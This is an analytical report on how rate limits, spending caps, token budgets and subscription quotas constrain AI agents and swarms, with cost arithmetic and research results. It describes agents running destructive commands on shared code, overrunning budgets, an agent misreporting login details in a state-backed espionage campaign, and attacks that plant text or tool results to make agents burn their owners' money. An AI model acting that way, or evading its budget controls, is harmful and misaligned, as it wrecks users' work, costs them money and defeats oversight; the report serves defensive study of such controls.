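For some harms, the inference required grows with the number of victims. Suppose a fraudster's agent holds a conversation of 20 replies with each target, and each reply uses 3,000 uncached input tokens and 200 output tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, each conversation costs 80 cents. A cap of $500 a month would seriously restrict mass fraud by allowing only 625 conversations, but a cap of $200,000 would allow 250,000 and barely affect it. The fraudster could also use a much cheaper model, because holding a persuasive conversation probably doesn't require the best one.

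Other harms need very little inference, as with the hijacked email assistant described earlier. An agent with broad permissions can also do damage with a single command. About two minutes into one stage of the Bun rewrite, agents sharing a copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the program that was running it. These accidents were minor, but the same kind of command run on a company's live database would be serious. Preventing that requires restricting the agent's permissions.

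Finding a weakness in software or cryptography may take a lot of inference, but exploiting it afterwards may take none. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, a cap of n attempts gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ that at least one succeeds. With p at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 39 per cent in 50 attempts and 99 per cent in 500. With p at 0.01 per cent, it is only about 5 per cent in 500 attempts. A cap therefore helps against searches that are hard for the model, but loses much of its value when a better model raises p. It also has to hold from the start, because limiting inference after one success may not stop the weakness from being exploited.

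The attack on HAWK was one such search. It cost $100,000, which is 200 times a Start customer's monthly allowance but half of a Scale customer's. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the people who broke it were trying to improve security. A hostile group with the same model and budget could have kept a similar discovery secret.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of an agent carrying out a large attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four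 to six decision points in each campaign. The model sometimes reported login details that did not work.

At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic treated that pace as evidence that the model was running most of the operation, since no person could have matched it.

Today's per-minute limits would not have stopped activity at that rate. Three requests a second is 180 a minute, less than a twentieth of the 4,000 that a Start customer may now send to Claude Opus 5.5. About 45 of the agents in the example would produce that many. If each request had 5,000 counted input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the activity would also have used less than half of each token limit. The old limit of 50 requests a minute would have slowed the attack, at least if it used a single account.

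A spending cap could have done more. At the example's 14.5 cents a call, 180 calls a minute would use up $500 in 19 minutes and $200,000 in a little over five days. But the requests at the peak came in bursts, and 5,000 of them would have cost only about $725. A state-sponsored group can afford many times that amount and can spread the work over several accounts.

The campaign ended because Anthropic detected it. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Ansari points out that supervising inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs, whereas supervising AI training involves a few customers running long jobs. Request counts can help a provider decide which accounts to examine, but it can't tell an intrusion from a busy programming team by a high count alone.

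### Whether delay helps defenders

OWASP argues that rate limits give people time to step in by slowing an agent down. Whether they give enough time depends on how quickly defenders can respond. If an attack needs W units of inference and the cap allows r units an hour, the attack takes at least W/r hours. If defenders need D hours to detect and stop the attack, the cap prevents it from finishing only if the attack would take less than D hours without the cap and more than D hours with it.

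The espionage case shows that a per-minute limit may add little delay. Sending 5,000 requests takes 28 minutes at three requests a second and 100 minutes at 50 requests a minute. The extra 72 minutes would make no practical difference to an investigation lasting ten days, but they might help a security team whose automatic system cuts off suspicious accounts within the hour. The group would also have needed time for its own decisions, which slowing the model does not lengthen.

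Limits on growth produce delays of a similar size. Anthropic now applies a "ramp limit", which lets a customer's use of a model rise each minute by at most one step above its recent peak. The step varies by model, but if it were 100,000 tokens, a customer starting near zero would need about 100 minutes to reach 10 million tokens a minute. That would give an automatic monitor time to react, but probably not a person who reads a report the next morning. Batch jobs and tokens read from the cache are exempt.

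Monthly spending caps can impose much longer delays. Under a cap of $1,000 a month, the inference for the HAWK attack would have taken more than eight years. That would give defenders time to find the weakness themselves or replace the scheme. The estimate holds only if the attacker keeps to one account and prices stay the same.

Delay can still help when an attack has many victims, even if the first few cannot be saved. Suppose an attacker has 30 targets, each target takes one agent a full day, and the defenders need ten days to shut the operation down. With 30 agents, the attacker finishes on the first day. Under a cap of one agent, the attacker reaches ten targets before the shutdown, and the other twenty escape. But the attacker can choose the order, so those ten will tend to be the most valuable targets.

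A slower attack may also take longer to notice. If a provider looks for sudden bursts of activity, a cap that holds an attacker to an ordinary pace will make the attack less noticeable, so D rises along with the length of the attack. The only response may be to stop the whole run, as with Cursor's swarm, which its operators could not steer once it had started.

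## Spending caps and token budgets inside agent systems

A provider's spending cap usually applies to a whole organisation or project, which may run many jobs at once, so it cannot stop one job that goes wrong without stopping the others. A customer that wants to limit a single agent or swarm therefore usually needs a budget in its own software. The software keeps a balance for the job and checks it before each request to the model. This is difficult for the same reason that a provider's rate limiting is: the length of the answer is unknown in advance.

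### Reserve, call, settle

A careful budget system reserves the most a request could cost and corrects the balance afterwards, as AWS's limiter does with tokens. Suppose an agent has $1 left and pays GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If it needs to send 20,000 uncached tokens and the developer has capped each answer at 4,000, the system reserves $0.40 and leaves $0.60 available until the request finishes.

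1. The software works out the worst case, which is 20 cents for the input and 20 cents for the longest possible answer. It deducts 40 cents, leaving 60. If the balance were under 40 cents, it would refuse the request without contacting the provider.
2. The model runs and writes 1,000 tokens.
3. The software reads the provider's usage record, finds that the call cost 25 cents, and returns the other 15 cents. The balance is now 75 cents.

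After three such calls, the agent has 25 cents left. A fourth would probably cost exactly that, but the software blocks it because it might cost 40 cents. The agent stays within its budget but leaves a quarter of it unspent.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way and handles every model and tool request. If the connection fails after a request has gone out, the gateway cannot determine whether the provider charged for it, so it keeps the reservation and does not blindly resend the request.

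Many budgets skip the reservation and simply add up the cost of finished calls, stopping once the total reaches the cap. In the example, such a budget would allow the fourth call, and if the model wrote 4,000 tokens in that call, the total would be $1.15. A single agent can exceed the cap by almost the cost of its most expensive call.

Ye and Tan (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Contracts* that their budgeting framework can overshoot a limit, because providers report total usage only when generation ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a session limit that covers an agent, its subagents and background work. This cap is also soft, because Copilot finishes a response already under way before it stops.

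In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared the two methods on an agent caught in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Five existing set-ups overspent in all 30 of their runs. Three of them limited only the number of steps or turns, which is a poor proxy for cost, and the other two checked spending after each call. Khan's own library, which reserves the money first, never overspent. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated, but the library also never overspent in a separate test of 160 runs at several levels of randomness.

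The reservation is only as accurate as the cost estimate behind it. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly reduced this to 1.0 to 1.1 times but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. In a trial with a working agent framework and a five-cent cap, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the rest.

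Many models now write out reasoning that the customer never sees but still pays for. Khan reports that on several reasoning models the output cap does not cover these hidden tokens, which can be 5 to 50 times as numerous as the visible ones. If so, step 1 underestimates the worst case for those models. The calculation still holds where a provider's cap includes reasoning, so developers have to check what the cap counts. For reasoning models, Khan advises relying first on the provider's own settings for limiting reasoning.

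Settling also relies on the provider's usage record. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by 138 per cent on average. Comparing the balance with the real bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23 per cent. Outright false reporting by a large provider seems unlikely, but Khan found four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one popular framework. A response that the customer cancels midway may also never produce a final figure.

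### When many agents share one balance

Parallel agents can overspend a shared budget even if each of them checks it first. Suppose a job has $1 left and 20 sub-agents are each about to make a call that costs 50 cents. They all read the balance at almost the same moment, see $1, and go ahead. Together they spend $10, which is $9 over budget. If they had taken turns, the first two would have used up the dollar and the other 18 would have stopped.

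If a spending check counts only finished calls, n agents running at once can exceed the cap by up to n times the cost of the most expensive call. A flaw that costs a single agent a few cents can therefore cost a swarm of 2,000 agents up to 2,000 times as much.

One remedy is an atomic counter, which combines the check and the deduction into a single operation that no other agent can interrupt. The first agent's reservation takes the balance to 50 cents before the second agent can read it, the second takes it to zero, and the counter rejects reservations from the other agents.

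The other remedy is to divide the budget before delegating. Each sub-agent can spend only its own share, so there is no common balance to misread. But the shares have to be large enough to be useful. If $1 is split equally among 20 agents, each gets five cents and none can afford a 50-cent call. The coordinating agent would do better to give two agents 50 cents each and leave the rest idle.

Khan tested both remedies with three sub-agents at a time, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, and the software reserved 31 for it.

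| Method | Budget | Calls allowed per run | Spent per run | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no protection | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, atomic reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unprotected version failed every time because Khan deliberately set a budget just too small for three calls. With a budget of 69 or more, the same faulty code would have appeared to work. The test therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often real systems run into it. Both protected versions were also more cautious than the budget required, allowing fewer than the two calls that would have fitted within 60.

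Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can forbid a program from copying a value or using it after giving it away. If a programmer hands the same budget to two sub-agents, the program does not compile. A correctly written atomic counter in Python kept to the cap equally well, and a four-line counter was enough for a single agent, but a programmer cannot forget the protection in Rust. The compiler's check works only within one running program, so a swarm spread over many machines needs a shared service to track the remaining budget.

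Ye and Tan generalise the division into a rule that the budgets an agent gives to the agents it creates may not add up to more than its own. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and surprises, and returning a finished agent's unused budget to a common pool. The rule applies at every level, so an agent cannot gain budget by creating more agents.

Limiting delegation can also help. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, which covers automated agent workflows, gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. At that rate, the tenth generation alone would contain 59,049 agents. By default, GitHub lets a workflow assign work to only one agent, so the number of agents grows linearly. Users can raise this limit, but they cannot turn off the ten-second delay that GitHub inserts between assignments.

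### Overruns on record

Khan's June 2026 paper also contains the largest catalogue so far of agents that spent more than their users intended. It covers 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in 21 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. Khan started with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidate reports and kept 110. These consist of the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a gap, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

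Retry loops were the most common problem, with 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 concerned costs that users could not see properly. Growing context and growing stored data accounted for 13 each. In 12 cases the framework had no working overall budget, and in 11 the problem came from delegating to several agents. Six reports concerned settings that the software silently dropped, and the other six concerned the unexpected cost of images and other media.

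Most of the losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150, from a single user, and one Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. Khan points out that developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but always after somebody had paid. That is partly an effect of studying bug reports, since users would rarely file one about an overrun that a budget had prevented.

The catalogue does not measure how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, counted no successful runs for comparison, and could not include closed products such as Cursor. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without the cost-related search terms and found relevant reports in 12 of them, but one person did all the classification, and the result still does not show how often runs exceed their budgets. The list of failure types is also tentative, because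 two people classifying the reports independently scored only 0.44 for agreement on the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored 0.84 on whether a report was a bug or a feature request.

Ye and Tan's paper opens with a much larger loss. Two agents in a four-agent research system began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan take the story from another source and give few details, so it is best treated as an anecdote. On these figures, the loop cost about $3 a minute, which would hardly stand out on a busy account, but a $500 cap would have ended it in under three hours.

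### What a tight budget does to the work

A budget that stops runaway agents may also stop useful work, and experiments so far have had mixed results. Ye and Tan's "contract" specifies the agent's input, required output, tools, resource and time limits, and conditions for success and for stopping. The agent receives updates on its remaining budget and may ignore them, but a separate monitor checks consumption after each action and halts the agent if it has reached a limit.

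In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without one. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent. Ye and Tan note that this fall is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

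The lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget probably caused most of the saving. The token cap is unlikely to have caused it, since the average run used only 7 per cent of the cap. A contract also made token use far more predictable, because a few runs without one went on for a very long time. This predictability matters more than average use to an operator worried about runaway agents.

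In a second experiment, three agents researched 50 topics under a shared budget. The coordinator never allocated more tokens than it had, which confirms that the software enforced the rule on delegation. But one agent used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000, so enforcing the rule on delegation does not guarantee that each agent stays within its share.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can manage a shared budget themselves. Models were given sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget per set. The budget was 20 or 80 per cent of what the same model used without a limit. In half of the tests, the models had no tools and the budget counted output tokens. In the other half, they worked as agents with a budget of tool actions and a running display of how many remained.

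Wang and colleagues also ran each problem separately and measured how often a model solved it at each level of spending. From this they calculated the best way to divide the budget among the six problems. Across six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects, this ideal division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 combinations and tied in the other. With the smaller budget and no tools, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 programming problems per set, compared with 3.12 under the ideal division.

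Comparing models with the ideal division is harsh, because that division relies on hindsight no model has during a test. A fairer comparison is with an equal split, which requires no knowledge. With the larger budget and no tools, an equal split did better than the model's own choices for at least three of the six models.

The models tended to spend their budget on problems in the order they appeared. Without tools and with a tight budget, the first problem took between 21 and 53 per cent of the output, although its position had nothing to do with its difficulty. In the agent setting, two of the six models never substantially changed strategy in response to what they found. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among those tested. However, general ability did not predict how well a model divided its budget, so newer models are not certain to do better.

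Simple rules imposed from outside helped in some cases. Wang and colleagues made three of the models try every problem once before returning to any, and a variant of this rule also limited repeated checks of the same answer. At least one of the two rules improved the result in six of nine combinations of model and subject. The first rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score as an agent from 2.60 to 4.10 but cut the weakest model's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48.

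A tight budget may limit what a swarm of agents achieves more than the size of the budget suggests, because the agents waste part of it. But an operator who learns to direct the spending can recover some of the lost output without raising the cap.

### When an attacker wants the budget spent

Chen and colleagues' gateway is part of a defence against attackers who use a document or tool they control to make an agent waste its owner's money. The attacker may plant long passages that the agent resends with every later request, return an enormous tool result, or send back errors that keep the agent retrying.

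In their design, a trusted program outside the agent divides the job into fixed subtasks before work starts. Each subtask gets a token budget once, based on what similar work needed under normal conditions. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask brings no new money, and the program releases the budget for the next subtask only after checking in the business's own records that the previous one is complete. If a subtask runs out, it can draw on a recovery fund that the whole job shares and that nothing can refill. At every moment, the ledger has to satisfy

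H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃,

where H is the job's total cap, S is what it has spent, P is what it has reserved for calls in progress, and the three remaining terms are the unspent money in subtasks, in the general pool and in the recovery fund. Because every token sits in exactly one of these places, S can never exceed H, provided that no call costs more than its reservation.

They tested the design with two small models on simulated customer-service tasks, and reported results under attack mainly for Qwen3.8-Flash. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76 per cent of the tasks both with and without the defence, and used almost the same number of tokens. The table compares the strongest version of each attack.

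| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence saved a lot only when the attack was expensive. In the first row, it reduced how much the attacker could add to the bill, but more tasks failed. For a business whose customers are waiting, a failed task may be worse than a few thousand wasted tokens. Without the recovery fund, the share of completed tasks, averaged over all strengths of the first attack, fell from 58 to 21 per cent.

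The comparison system had the same subtasks but no budget, so the experiment did not test whether this scheme works better than a plain cap on the whole job. The scheme also suits work that someone can plan in advance, such as changing a flight booking, rather than open-ended work such as looking for unknown flaws in software.

Only the gateway holds the credentials for the model, so an agent that tried to get more inference than its budget allowed would have no direct way to request it from the provider. A counter gives much weaker protection if it sits in code that the agent can edit or next to an API key that the agent can read.

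### What providers' spending caps do at the limit

A cap applied on the provider's servers doesn't depend on the customer's code, so it can catch mistakes that an internal budget misses. Some controls block use, while others only report it.

| Control | At the limit | What can still cost money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | Everything |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses requests for the organisation or project | A small excess, because enforcement lags |
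| ChatGPT workspace budget | Can pause metered use | – |
| Gemini API project cap | Stops use after about ten minutes | Use during the delay |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses new use of the service until the budget period ends | Requests in progress, use during reporting delays, storage and other standing resources |
| Copilot session limit | Ends an unattended run; otherwise asks the user whether to raise the limit | The response in progress |

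Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives the most explicit account of delays in enforcing spending caps. It puts the lag at about ten minutes and says customers must pay for anything used in that time. A swarm spending at the average rate of the Bun rewrite, about $10 a minute, could exceed its cap by about $100. Google also limits spending in any ten minutes, which should keep the excess smaller for new customers, at around $10 on the lowest paid tier.

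Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap on one service within one project. The cap stops new requests, but rented machines and storage keep running and costing money. If an agent has started a server, the cap on its model use will not shut it down. Google Cloud also sends notices at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the budget and advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can afford. According to IT Brief UK, the preview version covers only four services, and customers still pay any fixed fees they have committed to.

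A provider can change how a spending cap works without changing its name. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects in May 2024, the settings page warned that requests above the limit would be rejected. Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed the change because developers could now publish an odd demonstration without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. Later, in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that support staff had confirmed that the limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a later wording, under which requests continue "without interruption" above the budget. OpenAI's current documentation again offers a hard limit, alongside the alerts, but a customer who set a cap in 2024 and didn't check it again may have gone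 for a time without an enforced limit.

### Who can raise the budget

A working budget limits how much a runaway agent can spend on inference, but it doesn't limit any other losses the agent causes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a system for running long-lived agents, separates budgets from permissions because "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". An agent with 99 cents left in its budget still needs separate permission to delete a file.

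The operator can also change or remove the limit. Whoever manages a hard limit at OpenAI can remove it, and Google's project cap lasts until the customer changes it or turns it off. In an interactive session, GitHub's Copilot prompts the user to raise the limit and then continues from where it stopped. This is convenient and at least leaves the decision to a person, but someone who sees the prompt ten times a day will probably stop thinking about it.

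Within a large organisation, local settings can override a central spending cap. A provider's limits are nested, so the tightest one applies, but GitHub's agent workflows apply the most specific setting. An enterprise can set a default cap, which an organisation's value overrides. A repository's value overrides the organisation's, and the workflow's own file overrides them all. By default, GitHub also exempts users with write access to a repository from its limits on how often a person may start a workflow.

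In June 2026 the developer jonathanpeppers, in *[gh-aw] disable AI-credit guardrails (max-daily / max-ai)*, set the daily cap and the per-run cap to −1, which switched them off for two workflows in a repository of the .NET software project. One is a nightly search for bugs to fix, the kind of unattended job GitHub recommends a session limit for. There is no reason to think that anything went wrong, and the developer was entitled to make the change. But an operator who wanted to run a harmful swarm could do the same with two lines, and would then face only the limits the provider controls.

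## How subscription limits have been set and changed

Many people run agents on a monthly subscription instead of paying for each token. The provider sets the usage quota on these plans, and the subscriber cannot turn it off. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their quotas many times since July 2025, and the reasons they have usually given are useful evidence of what the quotas are for.

### Why a flat fee needs a quota

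A flat fee works as long as most subscribers use far less than the plan allows. People sleep, and a chatbot does nothing while its user reads the answer, but an agent can work all night. The cached agent in the earlier example would cost about $835 a day at API prices. At that rate, a $200 monthly fee pays for less than six hours of work, and a $20 fee for about 35 minutes. The provider's own costs are presumably lower than its API prices, but the gap between the fee and the price of a month's continuous use is very wide. In July 2025 Anthropic posted that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan, according to *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* in Tom's Guide. If that means dollars at API prices, the user received usage worth at least a hundred times the plan's price.

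Both companies have mostly used a five-hour quota and a weekly quota. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that the five-hour quota staggers use so that the servers don't overload. The weekly quota stops subscribers from using a month's worth in a day and then cancelling.

The weekly limit caps an agent's total use, and the five-hour limit slows how quickly it can reach that total. If a week's allowance equals ten five-hour allowances, a swarm of agents that exhausts every window as soon as it opens still needs at least 45 hours to use up the weekly allowance. Without the five-hour limit, it could do so in an afternoon.

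Larger plans come with larger quotas, often at a lower price per unit of use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Pro plans from $100 a month, with 5 or 20 times the limits of the $20 Plus plan. Anthropic's Max 20x plan cost $200 and allowed 20 times the use of its $20 Pro plan.

### What happens at the cap

ChatGPT subscribers who reach the limit can wait for a reset, upgrade their plan or buy credits, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Anthropic's subscribers have much the same options.

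Once an unattended agent uses up the included allowance, the service can start drawing on any credits the subscriber holds, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. Telling the agent "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step. Some subscribers can also turn on automatic reload, which charges their card whenever the balance falls below a chosen minimum. In OpenAI's example, the minimum is 100 credits and the target is 500, so a balance of 40 triggers a purchase of 460. At the listed rates for GPT-6 Astra, 500 credits would run the example agent for about 35 minutes. The subscriber can set a monthly maximum for reloads, but it doesn't cover manual purchases. If several tasks run at once, the balance can fall below zero.

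The subscriber's settings therefore decide whether the quota is a hard cap or a soft one. The agent stops at the quota if the subscriber has no credits, but if automatic reload is on with no monthly maximum, it continues for as long as the card payments go through.

OpenAI also gives away and sells resets, which restore a used allowance to 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes free resets that subscribers can save, and a setting called "Allow your assistant to use resets", which lets them ask Codex to use a saved reset once the main allowance is down to 10 per cent or less. This lets an agent refill its own quota, though only to a limited extent, because saved resets are few and they expire.

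The quotas handle parallel agents sensibly. Codex has a setting called Ultra that may start additional agents, and OpenAI's Codex rate card counts the tokens those agents use too, so a subscriber can't get more usage from one account by splitting a job among many agents.

### Anthropic's weekly limits of 2025

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that weekly limits would start a month later, in addition to its five-hour limits. One would cover all models and another only Claude Opus 4, its top model at the time. In an email to subscribers, which Stark Insider (2025) reproduces, the company said it had found account sharing, resale of access and "advanced usage patterns like running Claude 24/7 in the background", all of which were affecting capacity for everyone. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of users.

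Anthropic stated the allowance in hours rather than tokens. According to VentureBeat, most Max 20x subscribers could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4 each week. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance could keep at least one agent running continuously, and nearly three at the upper end. The Opus allowance could keep one agent running for between a seventh and a quarter of the week. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* reports 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4, which appears to be the figure for a cheaper plan. It adds that the hours depended on project size and on settings such as automatic approval of changes, and that people running several copies of Claude Code would reach the limit sooner.

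Anthropic had given round-the-clock use as a reason for the limits, but they did not end it. A top-plan subscriber could still run a Sonnet agent day and night, and anyone who hit the cap could buy more usage at API prices. Anthropic was more positive about such use in its public posts than in its email. In the posts it called such use "remarkable", said it wanted "to enable" it, and complained only that a few cases were very costly to support. According to VentureBeat, many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the behaviour of a few, although others thought the company had little choice.

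### Agent software from other companies

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to power agent software made by others, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source tool that lets people run agents continuously. Anthropic said in an email, reproduced in the discussion thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to put customers of its core products first. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw if they paid for "extra usage". Anthropic offered them a one-time credit ($200 for the email's recipient) and discounts of up to 30 per cent on usage they bought in advance.

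A commenter in the thread asked why the same quota couldn't apply to outside tools. The choice of software would make no difference if every subscriber used the whole quota, but a flat price depends on most of them leaving much of it unused, and an agent that never stops uses it all. Anthropic's Boris Cherny made roughly this point in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Outside software may also cost more for the same work if it makes poor use of the cache, as one of the programming agents compared earlier does.

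The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced cost increases of up to 50 times. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst whose assistant handled coding, document review and file organisation put the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day and called it unacceptable. At that rate, a single agent doing legitimate work would cost $750 to $1,500 a month.

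Anthropic partly reversed its position in May. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that the company planned to let paid subscribers use outside agent tools again, with a separate monthly credit. According to Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude, the credit would have been $20 on the Pro plan, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. Use beyond the credit would have been billed at API prices.

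The separate credit would also have covered "claude -p", Anthropic's own command for running Claude Code from a script. It would therefore have partly separated use by a person typing from use by a program calling the model. This is the closest either company has come to a separate quota for automated use. Even the largest credit would have run the example agent for less than six hours a month.

The plan never took effect. Anthropic paused it on 15 June, the day it was due to start, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Anthropic said use through the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code), scripts and third-party apps would continue to draw on the ordinary subscription limits. In October it added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans without taking anything away.

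The current rules still fit together awkwardly. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* states that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK. It forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscribers' accounts on their users' behalf or collecting subscribers' login credentials, but it allows a subscriber to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts. The rules depend on who holds the login and who pays, not on whether a person is supervising the agent.

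OpenAI has been more permissive, letting subscribers use their plan's allowance, and purchased credits if they wish, in eligible partner tools. The option is off until the subscriber turns it on.

### More capacity, then a partial cut

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers. It attributed both changes, and the higher API limits described earlier, to its new computing deals, above all the one with SpaceX. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said on stage that the deal's purpose was to raise subscribers' limits. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that the deal could bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, so the higher limits were expensive to provide.

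A week later Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes this as a temporary offer, extended to 19 August, that did not change the five-hour limits. The offer eventually lasted until mid-September.

During the promotion, Anthropic set a tighter limit on Claude Fable 5. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use only half of their allowance on the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Pro and Team Standard subscribers got a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for the model had been hard to manage. The Decoder expected the 50 per cent bonus to end that day, but Anthropic extended it.

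On 29 August Anthropic announced that weekly limits in Claude Code would rise permanently by 25 per cent from 14 September, and added in the next post of the thread that this was a 17 per cent reduction from the current level. Both figures are correct, because a promotion had temporarily raised the limits by 50 per cent. If the old standard limit was 100, the promotion raised it to 150 and the new standard was 125, which is 25 per cent more than 100 and about 17 per cent less than 150. Reece (2026), who quotes the announcement in full, called it convoluted and concluded that "It's actually bad news." *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) counted four successive end dates for the promotion and argued that an offer lasting four months is, in effect, the product. That seems fair as a description of how people plan their work, though Anthropic had always called the increase temporary and disclosed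 the cut in its own announcement.

At the end of October Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Weekly allowances stayed the same. Most existing subscribers qualified without doing anything, while newer accounts could remain under the cap.

### OpenAI's five-hour cap and its resets

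OpenAI made a similar change earlier and then partly undid it. In July 2026, after releasing GPT-5.6, it removed the five-hour limit on Codex and on ChatGPT Work, its agent for general office tasks. On 25 August it restored the limit for Plus subscribers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for both products, gave two reasons, which Mendes quotes in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. He said that the cap smooths the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep the weekly allowance generous, and that Plus subscribers, many of them new or casual users, were using up a whole week's allowance by accident and then wondering what had happened.

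The second reason describes a small restraint on runaway use, though OpenAI presents it as a convenience for the user. OpenAI did not apply the same protection to Pro subscribers, whose agents can use far more. In *Bad news*, Gangwar (2026) understood Sottiaux to mean that the cap might return for Pro subscribers in a couple of months, but OpenAI's current help page still lists only a weekly limit for their plans.

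According to 凤凰网's *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), a Chinese news report, some users did not believe the capacity argument because Sottiaux had recently said that OpenAI was not short of computing power. People who used Codex only at weekends complained that they could no longer use their full weekly allowance, and some asked for the cap to be optional.

While the five-hour cap was off, OpenAI also repeatedly reset the weekly allowance. Woolf counted six resets for Codex users in nine days: one on 9 July, two on 10 July, and one each on 14, 15 and 17 July. OpenAI also gave out saved resets on 12 and 13 July. A subscriber who received both and could exhaust a full allowance between resets would have had eight weekly allowances in those nine days. Someone running a swarm of agents would have gained the most, since hardly anyone working by hand could use that much. Woolf, who was trying to use as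 much as possible, usually had more than half of the allowance left when a reset arrived.

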